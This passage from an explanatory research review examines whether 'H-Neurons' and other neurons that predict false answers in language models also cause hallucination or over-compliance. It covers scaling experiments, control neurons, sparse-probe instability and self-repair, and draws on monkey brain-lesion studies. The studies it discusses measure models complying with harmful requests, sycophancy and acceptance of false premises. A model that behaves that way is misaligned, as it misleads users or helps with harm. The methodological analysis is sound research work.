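How much of the H-Neurons results this could explain depends on the decoding method. For harmful requests and open-ended sycophancy questions, Gao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a loss of confidence could have changed the compliance rates. For FalseQA and FaithEval they used greedy decoding, and shrinking all the logits equally does not change which token ranks first. Compliance generally rose on those tests too, so lower confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

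To isolate the role of normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation factor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the factor was fixed. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B.

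A single entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident when a text repeats itself. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. This neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the error when the model is confidently wrong. A probe trained to detect false answers might well select a neuron of this kind. Gao and colleagues did not test whether any H-Neurons work through normalisation.

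Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which move the model's probabilities towards or away from each token's frequency in general text. Scaling one could change the relative probability of a common word and a rare one, whatever the question. The researchers studied only the last layer, where a neuron's output goes straight to the final normalisation. Neurons in earlier layers may also change confidence, but their effects are harder to trace because every later layer can alter them.

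### Does a neuron's contribution grow in proportion to α?

Gao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that scaling has a predictable effect. It uses CETT, the length of a neuron's contribution divided by the length of its layer's output y. After scaling, the ratio becomes:

CETTⱼ(α) = ‖αzⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖y + (α − 1)zⱼwⱼ‖

A single neuron usually contributes very little to y, so the denominator hardly changes and the ratio is about α times its original value. They conclude that the neuron's functional importance varies linearly with α.

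The algebra is correct for one small neuron, but it covers only that neuron's share of its own layer's output. The experiments scaled a whole set of neurons and measured behaviour. The table uses invented lengths to compare one neuron with a group of ten. The layer's output has length 10 before scaling, each neuron contributes a vector of length 0.2, and the group's vectors all point the same way.

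| Neurons scaled | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 3 if proportional | Actual share at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, pointing along the output | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
| Ten, pointing along the output | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Ten, at right angles to the rest of the output | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ten, pointing against the output | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The approximation is good for one neuron but poor for ten. In the last row, the ten neurons normally cancel part of what the rest of the layer contributes. Tripling them shortens the layer's output from 10 to 6, which is also the length of their tripled contribution.

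This may not matter much in Gemma-3-4B, which has only about 35 H-Neurons, unless several are in the same layer. It would still be worth checking that each one's contribution is small, because some neurons contribute far more than average. Entropy neurons, for example, have unusually long output vectors.

A neuron's share of its layer's output also differs from its share of the model's state. If a neuron contributes a vector of length 2, tripling its activation adds a vector of length 4. That is a 4% change in a residual stream of length 100, but a 20% change in one of length 20. The CETT values would be the same in both cases.

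Scaled neurons in different layers can compound each other's effects. If neuron B's activation is proportional to that of neuron A in an earlier layer, tripling A's activation also triples B's. When the researcher then triples B directly, it reaches nine times its normal activation. A third neuron in the chain would reach 27 times. This is an extreme case because real neurons have many inputs, but the effect of scaling a set of neurons can grow much faster than α.

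The compliance rate need not change in proportion to α − 1, even where the log-odds do. The argument by Gao and colleagues does show that α is a sensible measure of dose for a single neuron, much as microamperes are for an electrode, but how the model's answers depend on the dose has to be measured.

### Measuring the side effects

The simplest way to look for side effects is to test the model on unrelated tasks. When Newsome and colleagues damaged part of MT in one monkey, the monkey became worse at judging motion but could still judge the orientation of a stationary pattern as well as before. Language-model researchers can test arithmetic, translation or programming at every value of α they use in the main experiment. They can also choose tasks based on what activates the neurons. If a neuron is most active on lists of dates, questions about history are more likely to reveal a side effect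 than a standard arithmetic test.

Fluency is quick to measure on ordinary text, usually as perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. If the average natural logarithm of those probabilities falls from −2.0 to −2.3, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 10.0. A normal perplexity does not rule out side effects, because an average over thousands of words can hide a large change in a few. Researchers should also read some of the model's answers, since a model that repeats one phrase over and over can assign that phrase a high probability.

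Output entropy shows whether scaling changed the model's confidence. If it did, researchers can run the unscaled model at a temperature that gives the same average entropy as the scaled model. If compliance changes as much as it did under scaling, the change in confidence may be enough to explain the result. Researchers can also hold the final normalisation factor at its unscaled value, as Stolfo and colleagues did, to see how much of the effect remains.

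To measure changes in later layers, researchers can run the scaled and unscaled models on the same text and subtract one internal state from the other at each layer. The text must be identical because different words would also change the internal states. Dividing the length of the difference by the length of the unscaled state gives the relative change, which researchers can compare with the change caused by rewording a prompt without altering its meaning. If scaling a few dozen neurons changes the later layers several times as much as rewording does, the scaled model's answers are weak evidence of how the model normally decides.

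However, the size of the change is only a rough guide to its importance. An entropy neuron can lengthen the final state considerably without changing the ranking of the tokens, while a much smaller change along the direction that separates "yes" from "no" can reverse an answer. It is therefore useful to probe the later layers as well. Probes for the text's language or the question's topic, for instance, could show whether scaling has altered information unrelated to compliance.

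## Comparing the chosen neurons with control neurons

Scaling any set of neurons disturbs a model to some extent, so a change in the model's answers is evidence about the chosen neurons only if scaling comparable neurons has a smaller or different effect. Newsome and colleagues had an unusually good comparison because they stimulated two neighbouring sites with opposite preferred directions. The monkey's choices shifted in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would not have caused.

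The nearest equivalent in a language model would be the neurons with negative weights, whose activity lowers the probe's estimate that an answer is false. If amplifying the H-Neurons made a model more compliant and amplifying these neurons made it less compliant, general disturbance would be unlikely to explain both effects. Gao and colleagues did not scale these neurons or any other controls. In 2026, four studies intervened on neurons that predict false answers and compared the effect with that of intervening on random neurons.

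### Which control answers which doubt

| Control neurons | Doubt they address |
|---|---|
| Random neurons from the whole model | Would disturbing any neurons do the same? |
| Random neurons from the same layers | Are these layers especially sensitive? |
| Neurons with equally large contributions | Do the chosen neurons matter only because they are large? |
| Neurons chosen for another task | Would any important neurons do the same? |
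| Neurons correlated with the chosen ones | Are these particular neurons special, or is a larger group involved? |

Changing even randomly chosen neurons can have a large effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) took the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule and replaced their activations with an average value, which lowered performance by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so the choice of units accounted for only about a quarter of the 7.88% drop.

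Random neurons from the whole model will mostly be in different layers from the chosen ones. This matters because later layers can amplify or correct a change made early in the model, while a change in the last layer goes almost straight to the logits. Drawing as many control neurons from each layer as there are chosen neurons in that layer removes this difference.

For a fair comparison, control neurons should have a similar CETT to the chosen neurons on the same tokens. This is especially important in scaling experiments, because tripling the activation of an almost inactive neuron does very little. The probe tends to select neurons with a high CETT during false answers, while a typical random neuron may contribute hardly anything. If each chosen neuron contributes a vector of length 0.2 and each random neuron one of length 0.02, the same α changes the chosen neurons' contributions by ten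 times as much.

Matching the neurons one by one may not be enough, because their contributions can add up or cancel out. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a way to match the total instead. The experimenters add random features one at a time until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the chosen features. (These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a model's activations using a large set of features, few of which are active at once.)

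The damage from removing a feature can depend on both its size and its role. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features tied to a single token with random features of similar magnitude. Removing the single-token features did more damage even among the quarter with the smallest activations, so size did not fully explain the difference. The difference was greater among features with larger activations.

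*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) used several controls to study "keystone neurons", a small set whose removal makes a model's performance collapse. Removing random neurons from the same layers and modules did only limited damage. Removing neurons with unusually large weights lowered performance but did not reproduce the collapse.

Neurons chosen for another task are a demanding control because they also matter to the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used this comparison in Qwen2.5-32B. Disabling the neurons most important for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points and accuracy on tasks from other domains by only 0.4 points. This difference is so large that the choice of random control neurons would hardly matter.

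When the difference is smaller, one or two random sets are not enough. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets did far more damage than the rest because they happened to include neurons the model relies on heavily. The spread in damage kept growing as the experimenters drew more sets. They eventually compared each chosen set with 320 random ones, and in the fully trained model only 8 of 16 chosen sets did more damage than every random set.

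The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. With five random sets, chosen neurons that are no different from random ones still have a 1 in 6 chance of producing the largest effect. With 19 sets the chance is 1 in 20, and with 320 it is 1 in 321.

### Two studies with almost no effect

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether neurons that predict false answers also cause them. They selected neurons separately for six kinds of task: trivia, legal cases, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. They then scaled these neurons in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 new questions per task. As a control, they did the same with random neurons from anywhere in the model.

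Removing the chosen neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. If these neurons caused errors, removing them should have lowered the error rate. Tripling their activations lowered the error rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons barely changed the error rate at any α.

The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely. But effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average over three models and six tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi also used greedy decoding, which can hide small shifts. They did not include a positive control, such as neurons already known to affect these answers, to show that the test could detect an effect.

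Their study also differs from the original in two ways. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a neutral sentence labelled as positive, although a model that makes this mistake hasn't invented anything. And they multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, without taking the absolute value or dividing by the length of the layer's output. Activations of −0.5 and 0.5 therefore get opposite scores, whereas CETT gives them the same score.

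Their main finding was that probes separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC (the AUC described earlier) of 0.783 on the task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other tasks. Chance is 0.5. Probes transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so the activity that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers in moral judgements. Some of these test sets were small, with as few as 26 answers.

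Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between three sets of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87 in Gemma-3-4B. The predictive signal therefore seems to transfer between similar tasks, but much less between trivia questions and judgements about code.

Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected and random neurons in the study of medical hallucination mentioned earlier. They tested four models, three of them trained on medical text, on four sets of medical questions. They steered neurons at a single layer, the one where a probe best detected false answers. Steering the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, and steering random neurons moved it by 0.008. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096.

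This interval barely includes zero, so the selected neurons may well have had a slightly larger effect. But both effects were tiny, and stronger steering did not reliably change the probability of a correct answer. Vankadaru and colleagues also compared targeted steering with the controls for each model on each set of questions, and none of these 16 comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

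Some of the comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect. Vankadaru and colleagues tested the interventions on a fifth of their data. On one question set, Llama-3.1-8B had given only 89 false answers, which leaves about 18 for the test. The researchers also steered one layer at a time, so their result does not rule out an effect from changing several layers together.

Random neurons were nearly as good as selected ones at detecting hallucinations. In every model, a probe that used 500 random neurons from the best layer came within 0.01 AUROC of the best probe. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets performed about as well by about 300. This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, who compared very small sets. The comparison suggests that information about false answers is spread across many neurons, and that selection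 mainly helps a probe work with fewer of them.

### When both directions lower accuracy

Cavus and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about control. They scaled nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA and seven in MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the same model, on BioASQ. Each condition used 500 new questions and five random seeds. The control neurons came from the same layers as the chosen ones. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

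| | Unmodified | Suppressed (α = 0) | Amplified (α = 2) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the neurons changed accuracy significantly on both sets (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues say this confirms that the neurons causally control hallucination, because suppressing random neurons did not reproduce the effect.

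However, removing the neurons made the model less accurate on both sets, when it should have become more accurate if the neurons cause false answers. Amplifying them lowered accuracy too. This pattern would fit if any change from the neurons' normal activity slightly harms the model. It would also fit if the neurons help the model find the right answer, even though they are most active when it fails.

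Cavus and colleagues' scoring allows an explanation more favourable to the H-Neurons. When they selected the neurons, they counted any explicit refusal to answer as incorrect. If they scored the scaling test the same way, a model that became more cautious and replaced some correct answers with "I don't know" would have lost accuracy without hallucinating more. Counting false answers and refusals separately would test this explanation.

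The p-values compare suppression with the unmodified model, so they do not show that the chosen neurons differ from random ones. On TriviaQA, scaling random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from suppressing the chosen neurons. The difference is one point, or about five questions in 500. On BioASQ, scaling random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the chosen neurons lowered it. Random neurons are unlikely to have been impairing the model's biomedical knowledge, so a change of this size is probably weak evidence about hallucination.

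Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the model's other abilities, so general damage to the model remains a possible explanation. Their results show that scaling as few as seven neurons can measurably change a model's answers, but they do not show that these neurons produce hallucinations.

### A more positive result with fake citations

The best evidence that such neurons affect factual errors comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a database and the web. They selected separate neurons for errors in each field, using a more careful method than a single sparse probe. When they repeated the selection with shuffled labels, no neuron qualified.

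The table gives the percentage of correct entries in each field. The removal and amplification columns show the effect of removing or amplifying the neurons selected for that field.

| Field | Neurons | Unmodified | Removed | Amplified (× 4) | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
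| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

For titles and authors, accuracy rose when Chen and colleagues removed the neurons and fell when they amplified them. We would expect this pattern if the neurons caused errors, and none of the other three studies found it. But removal lowered accuracy for years and venues and made almost no difference for DOIs. Averaged over the five fields, removal raised accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point.

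The result looks much stronger when compared with removing random neurons, with an average advantage of 8.6 points. But 7.6 of those points come from the accuracy lost by removing random neurons, which lowered accuracy in every field. The comparison is therefore good evidence that removing the chosen neurons is less harmful than removing random ones, but weaker evidence that removing the chosen neurons corrects errors.

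The damage from random removal is surprisingly large, since the model has about 1.8 million of these neurons. Chen and colleagues drew five random sets but report only the average result. If four sets had left title accuracy at 76.3% and one had reduced it to zero, the average would be 61.0%, close to the reported 59.9%. One set could therefore account for most of the fall in title accuracy, and results for the individual sets would show whether it did.

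The samples were also small, with 100 references per condition (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt). The 6.5-point improvement in title accuracy amounts to six or seven references, and its 95% margin of error would be about 11 points if the references were independent. Title accuracy varied from almost zero on some topics to over 90% on others, so ten topics may not be representative.

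Chen and colleagues tested significance by treating the five fields as five pairs of measurements. The lowest p-value their test can give with five pairs is 1/32, or 0.031, which is what they found for amplification. The comparison between removing chosen neurons and removing random ones gave p = 0.062. Neither p-value measures how much the results would vary with new topics.

Each field's neurons can also serve as controls for the other fields. Titles and authors improved most when Chen and colleagues removed the neurons selected for those fields, as the hypothesis predicts. But for years, venues and DOIs, removing another field's neurons gave better results than removing the field's own. For venues, removing the venue neurons gave the worst result of all.

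The amplification results are also mixed. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage. Quadrupling the activations of the 30 DOI neurons lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points, while accuracy in the other four fields rose. General damage is unlikely to explain that result, although Chen and colleagues did not amplify any random neurons for comparison.

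### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is the behaviour the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues found that scaling H-Neurons changed compliance, while all four follow-up studies measured whether answers were correct. In the replication on Gemma-3-4B, scaling the H-Neurons affected compliance more than scaling random neurons did. These results do not contradict each other, because a model can become more willing to accept a false premise without becoming worse at trivia. But they count against the idea that the neurons behind over-compliance are also a major cause of ordinary factual errors.

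The studies also scaled different numbers of neurons. Cavus and colleagues scaled nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B, about a quarter as many as Gao and colleagues scaled in the same model. Chen and colleagues scaled up to 224 neurons and quadrupled their activations, so their larger effects are not surprising. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened in only one layer, so later layers could have corrected the change.

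Answer length may also matter, because a multiple-choice answer can depend on a single token, while a title is correct only if the model gets every word right. If a disturbance changes 1% of tokens at random, it will change about 1% of one-token answers but nearly 10% of ten-token titles. This would make citations more sensitive to any intervention, and might partly explain why random removal did so much damage.

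Small samples make the remaining disagreement hard to resolve. Suppose that scaling the chosen neurons instead of random ones turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. A study would need about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting this difference of one percentage point, and none of the four studies had that many for a single model and task. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. The positive result for citations needs to be repeated with more topics and with random neurons matched for size.

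### Why a good predictor may give little control

A probe needs only a correlation between a neuron's activity and false answers. Whether scaling the neuron changes the answer depends on what its output does in later layers. Let u be the direction in the model's state that raises the log-odds of a false answer. Under the same linear approximation as before, scaling neuron j changes those log-odds by:

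(α − 1)zⱼ(wⱼ · u)

The dot product wⱼ · u measures how far the neuron's output vector points along u. CETT doesn't include it. The table shows three neurons with the same activation, 2, and output vectors of the same length, so their CETT values on this prompt are identical.

| wⱼ · u | Change in log-odds of a false answer when α = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 |

The neuron in the middle row might respond to unfamiliar names, so it would predict false answers well without causing them. The neuron in the last row makes the false answer less likely. It could still be most active when the model is wrong, if it responds to the model's uncertainty but is too weak to change the outcome. Removing such a neuron would make the model less accurate, and Cavus and colleagues observed a change in that direction. Other neurons may carry the same signal, so changing a few may have little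 effect even if they contribute.

Research on this problem began before the work on hallucination. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons by how much they revealed about grammatical properties such as tense and number. They compared two rankings based on probes with a simpler one based on how much a neuron's average activity differed between, say, singular and plural words. The simpler ranking was not the best for predicting these properties, but when they changed the highest-ranked neurons, it was better at finding neurons that the model used.

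They also found that prediction accuracy can depend more on the type of probe than on the choice of neurons. In some cases, a probe given randomly ranked neurons, or even those ranked least informative, was more accurate than another type of probe given its own top-ranked neurons. Comparing chosen and random neurons is therefore fair only if both sets are tested with the same type of probe, as in the detection tests by Gao and colleagues.

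A signal that can be read from a model can sometimes also be used to control it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal states that distinguishes one language from another, and adding it reliably changed the output language. The most effective layer varied between models and language pairs. Vankadaru and colleagues steered at the layer where detection was best, which may not have been the best layer for control.

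A behavior that is easier to detect may even be harder to control. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that as models got larger, hallucinated answers became easier to distinguish from grounded ones but harder to suppress by changing a few neurons. The proposed explanation is that larger models entangle the hallucination signal more deeply with the processing that produces correct answers. If so, a high detection score is an especially poor guide to the effect of scaling neurons in a large model.

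### Why sparse regression gives an arbitrary list

Which neurons these studies choose also depends on chance features of the data, because of how an ℓ1 penalty treats correlated neurons. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same CETT, and the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 1. Any split of this total gives the same predictions, so the splits can differ only in their penalty. The table compares three splits, leaving out the constant λ.

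| Weight on A | Weight on B | ℓ1 penalty | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ℓ1 penalty is the same in every row, while the ℓ2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is smallest when the weight is split evenly. Real neurons are never perfectly correlated, so one of them will predict slightly better in a particular sample, and under an ℓ1 penalty it may receive all the weight. With different questions, the other neuron might have received it, and a researcher would then report a different "hallucination neuron" even though the model had not changed.

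Neuroscientists face the same problem when they estimate which part of an image makes a cell in the retina respond. *Structured Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Receptive Fields in Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2026) points out that neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so sparse regression may pick one pixel from a group almost at random. Grouping neighbouring pixels is a fairly natural remedy, because the researchers want to find a region rather than a single pixel. Neurons in an MLP have no meaningful neighbours, so researchers have to identify groups by other means, such as correlated activity.

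Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for studies that claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons:

- **Correlation:** whether each chosen neuron has a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set.
- **Stability:** whether repeating the selection on resampled data gives the same neurons.
- **Choice of penalty:** whether an ℓ2 probe gives its largest weights to the same neurons.
- **Control neurons:** whether scaling random neurons from the same layers has the same effect.
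- **Overlap:** whether other datasets and models lead to the same neurons.

In Gemma-3-4B, the chosen neurons did poorly on the first three checks. Of the 22, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the set. Resampling the trivia data gave sets with an average overlap of 0.47, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of ten, this means about six or seven shared neurons. The overlap with an ℓ2 probe was even smaller, as its highest-ranked neurons included one of the ten trivia neurons and none of the four for NQ-Open.

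The neurons selected for different datasets overlapped only slightly, but far more than chance would predict. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, whereas two random sets of about ten neurons from 348,160 would almost never share one. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The method therefore finds something real about the model, but the list it produces is only one of several that would have predicted about as well.

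Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by two measures of activity, one of which was CETT. The probes were about equally accurate with either measure, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model. The study's sparse probes also kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer, so an ℓ1 penalty does not always produce a short list.

Chen and colleagues used two methods that can make the selection more stable. They used an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and so tends to keep correlated neurons together. They also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. Repeating the selection makes the list less dependent on a particular sample, but a group of interchangeable neurons could still be excluded if each one appeared in only a third of the runs.

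But correlated neurons aren't always interchangeable. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron's activity accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) distinguishes lasting correlations from those that exist only in a particular dataset. For example, two neurons might rise and fall together on trivia questions because both respond to obscure names, but behave differently on legal questions. Even neurons with identical activity can have different output vectors, so they may be equally good predictors but have opposite effects on the answer.

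Correlated neurons are therefore the most informative control for a claim about particular neurons. If scaling the correlated neurons changes the model's answers as much as scaling the chosen ones, the larger group shares the effect. If scaling the correlated neurons changes the answers much less, even though the two sets predict false answers equally well and contribute equally to their layers, then the chosen neurons' activity alone does not explain their influence. Cavus and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it.

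## Removing the neurons and allowing for compensation

Setting α to 0 is a simple way to test whether a behaviour depends on a set of neurons, but the result can mislead in either direction. If the behaviour survives, the neurons may not have been involved, or other parts of the system may have taken over. The behaviour may also collapse, either because the neurons produced it or because their sudden loss disturbed the parts that normally do. Neuroscientists have run into both problems, mostly when a repeated measurement gave a different answer.

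### Recovery after damage to area MT

Newsome and Paré published their results on damage to MT in 1988, two years before the stimulation results. They injected a neuron-killing toxin into the part of MT that responded to the area where the dots would appear. A single injection usually destroyed only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, Newsome and colleagues report, the monkey needed three to eight times as much motion strength to reach its usual standard of 82% correct. A monkey that had needed 5% of the dots to move together would now have needed between 15% and 40%.

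The damage did not affect the monkey's ability to judge faint stationary patterns. Its thresholds for moving dots also stayed the same on the other side of the visual field, which the undamaged hemisphere handles, so the monkey had not simply become tired or less thirsty. A second monkey showed the same results.

With daily practice, the monkey returned to its old thresholds within a week. In another monkey, the experimenters destroyed all of MT on one side. That monkey never fully recovered, but its lasting deficit was smaller than the one in the first week. Newsome and colleagues attribute the quick recovery partly to the small size of the single-injection lesions, and they infer from the complete lesion that pathways outside MT can also take over some of its function. An experimenter who had waited a week before testing the first monkey would have found no deficit.

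### Silencing that stops affecting choices

Compensation can be much faster than this. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to silence small clusters of MT neurons that they had made light-sensitive. Two monkeys judged whether motion was leftward or rightward, with the light on during a random half of the trials. Silencing should have the opposite effect to electrical stimulation, and at first it did. Over the first 500 trials of a session, the monkeys' choices shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 3.5% of the dots. In later trials the shift was only 0.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

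The light still worked in the later trials, when it reduced the activity of the neurons near the electrode by 40%, compared with 28% in the early trials. The monkeys also had little to gain from correcting the bias, because they earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light on. In the laboratory's earlier microstimulation data from one of the monkeys, the effect of the current stayed stable throughout the session.

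Fetsch and colleagues also found signs of compensation within a single trial. Early in the session, the light shifted choices by 4.7% when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, but by only 0.6% when they lasted longer. The experimenters mixed the durations at random, and the light suppressed the first few hundred milliseconds of activity equally in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain. They suggest, speculatively, that later brain areas treat the suppressed signal as unreliable and turn to other sources. The effects were small, and most single sessions showed no reliable effect when analysed as a whole. The comparisons also leave out trials on which the light reduced activity by less than 25%, a cut-off the experimenters call arbitrary.

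The evidence from the lateral intraparietal area is stronger because the initial effect was larger. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced this area in one hemisphere of four monkeys, using a drug in three and an engineered receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two lights appeared first. All four became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when the evidence favoured that target, compared with 80% to 100% when it favoured the other.

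In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received the drug, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next, although they had at least three days off in between. Recordings showed that the area stayed silent throughout. At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys still preferred a piece of fruit on the unaffected side, so the compensation was specific to the trained task.

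Two earlier studies silenced the same area and found a very small effect or none. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex, and they suspect that the neurons left active in the earlier studies quickly compensated. They also found no effect in one session when they injected less than half the usual amount, but this was the monkey's fourth session, and compensation would have weakened the effect by then anyway. Brain imaging is consistent with other areas taking over. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, several areas in both hemispheres became more active when monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite the silencing.

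### When silencing disturbs the parts that do the work

The opposite error is to credit an area with a behaviour it does not produce. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared temporary silencing with permanent damage in rats and songbirds. Suddenly silencing an area severely impaired behaviour that animals could still perform, or soon recovered, after permanently losing the same area. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that, in the songbird, the silencing had disturbed a second area that received signals from the first. The behaviour returned once the second area had readjusted its activity, even though the first area was gone.

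The MT lesions raise the same doubt. Newsome and colleagues considered the possibility that MT merely supplies a steady drive to another area, which carries the signals about direction. They therefore recorded from MT neurons while the monkeys did the task. One neuron's activity distinguished the two directions at a motion strength of 4.4%, while the monkey needed 6.1%. Signals in MT are therefore precise enough to support the monkey's judgements, which a steady drive would not be.

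A language model can have the same problem in a simple form. Suppose a neuron has an activation close to 2 on every prompt. It carries almost no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with its constant output present, so setting it to zero may damage the model's answers. Researchers can instead replace each activation with the neuron's average over many prompts. If a behaviour fails with the neuron set to zero but survives with it set to its average, the neuron was probably supplying a constant that later layers rely on.

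### Measuring direct and total effects

A language model can compensate for removed neurons within a single forward pass (the run through the layers that produces one token), over the tokens of an answer, or through further training. A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so it cannot recover over trials and days, as the animals did, unless someone retrains it.

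Compensation within a forward pass is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, detected it by measuring the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect of removing a layer is the change in the logits when every other layer keeps the output it had in the intact model. The total effect is the change when the outputs of later layers can change too. The total effect should usually be larger, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts.

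Removing an attention layer that raised the logit of the model's answer often caused a later attention layer to raise it more. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as:

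self-repair = total change in the logit − direct change in the logit

For example, suppose the log-odds that a model complies with a request are 5.0, and one neuron directly contributes 2 logits of this. Removing the neuron would leave 3.0 if the rest of the model didn't compensate, but the researchers measure 4.4. The total change is −0.6 and the direct change is −2, so the self-repair is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4 logits, or 70% of the neuron's direct contribution. The probability of compliance falls from 99.3% to 98.8%, whereas without self-repair it would have fallen to 95.3%.

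At least two different arrangements would produce these numbers. In one, a later neuron always cancels 70% of what the removed neuron contributes, so it adds −1.4 in the intact model and nothing after the removal. In the other, a later neuron acts as a backup that adds 0.2 in the intact model and 1.6 after the removal. The table gives the log-odds of complying in each case.

| Later neuron | Intact | Original neuron removed | Later neuron removed | Both removed |
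|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 70% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Backup | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

If the later neuron cancels part of the original neuron's output, the original neuron's net contribution is 0.6 logits, and removing it measures that correctly. If the later neuron is a backup, the original neuron contributes 2 logits, and the removal test understates this by more than two-thirds. Removing both neurons distinguishes the two cases. With a backup, removing both loses 2.2 logits, far more than the 0.6 and 0.2 lost by removing each neuron alone.

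Comparing direct and total effects works best for neurons in the later layers. An early neuron may have almost no direct effect and still matter a great deal, because it acts through the layers that follow. McGrath and colleagues found that removal in the early layers of their model had large total effects and almost no direct ones.

### How the rest of the model makes up the loss

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was very uneven. For the same head, later components might restore most of the loss on one token and very little on the next, and sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed. An average of 70% could therefore include prompts on which the removed component was essential.

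Some of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that cancel an earlier head's contribution, as in the first row of the table. These neurons differed between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda identified the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Researchers therefore cannot expect to find one fixed set of compensating neurons to switch off.

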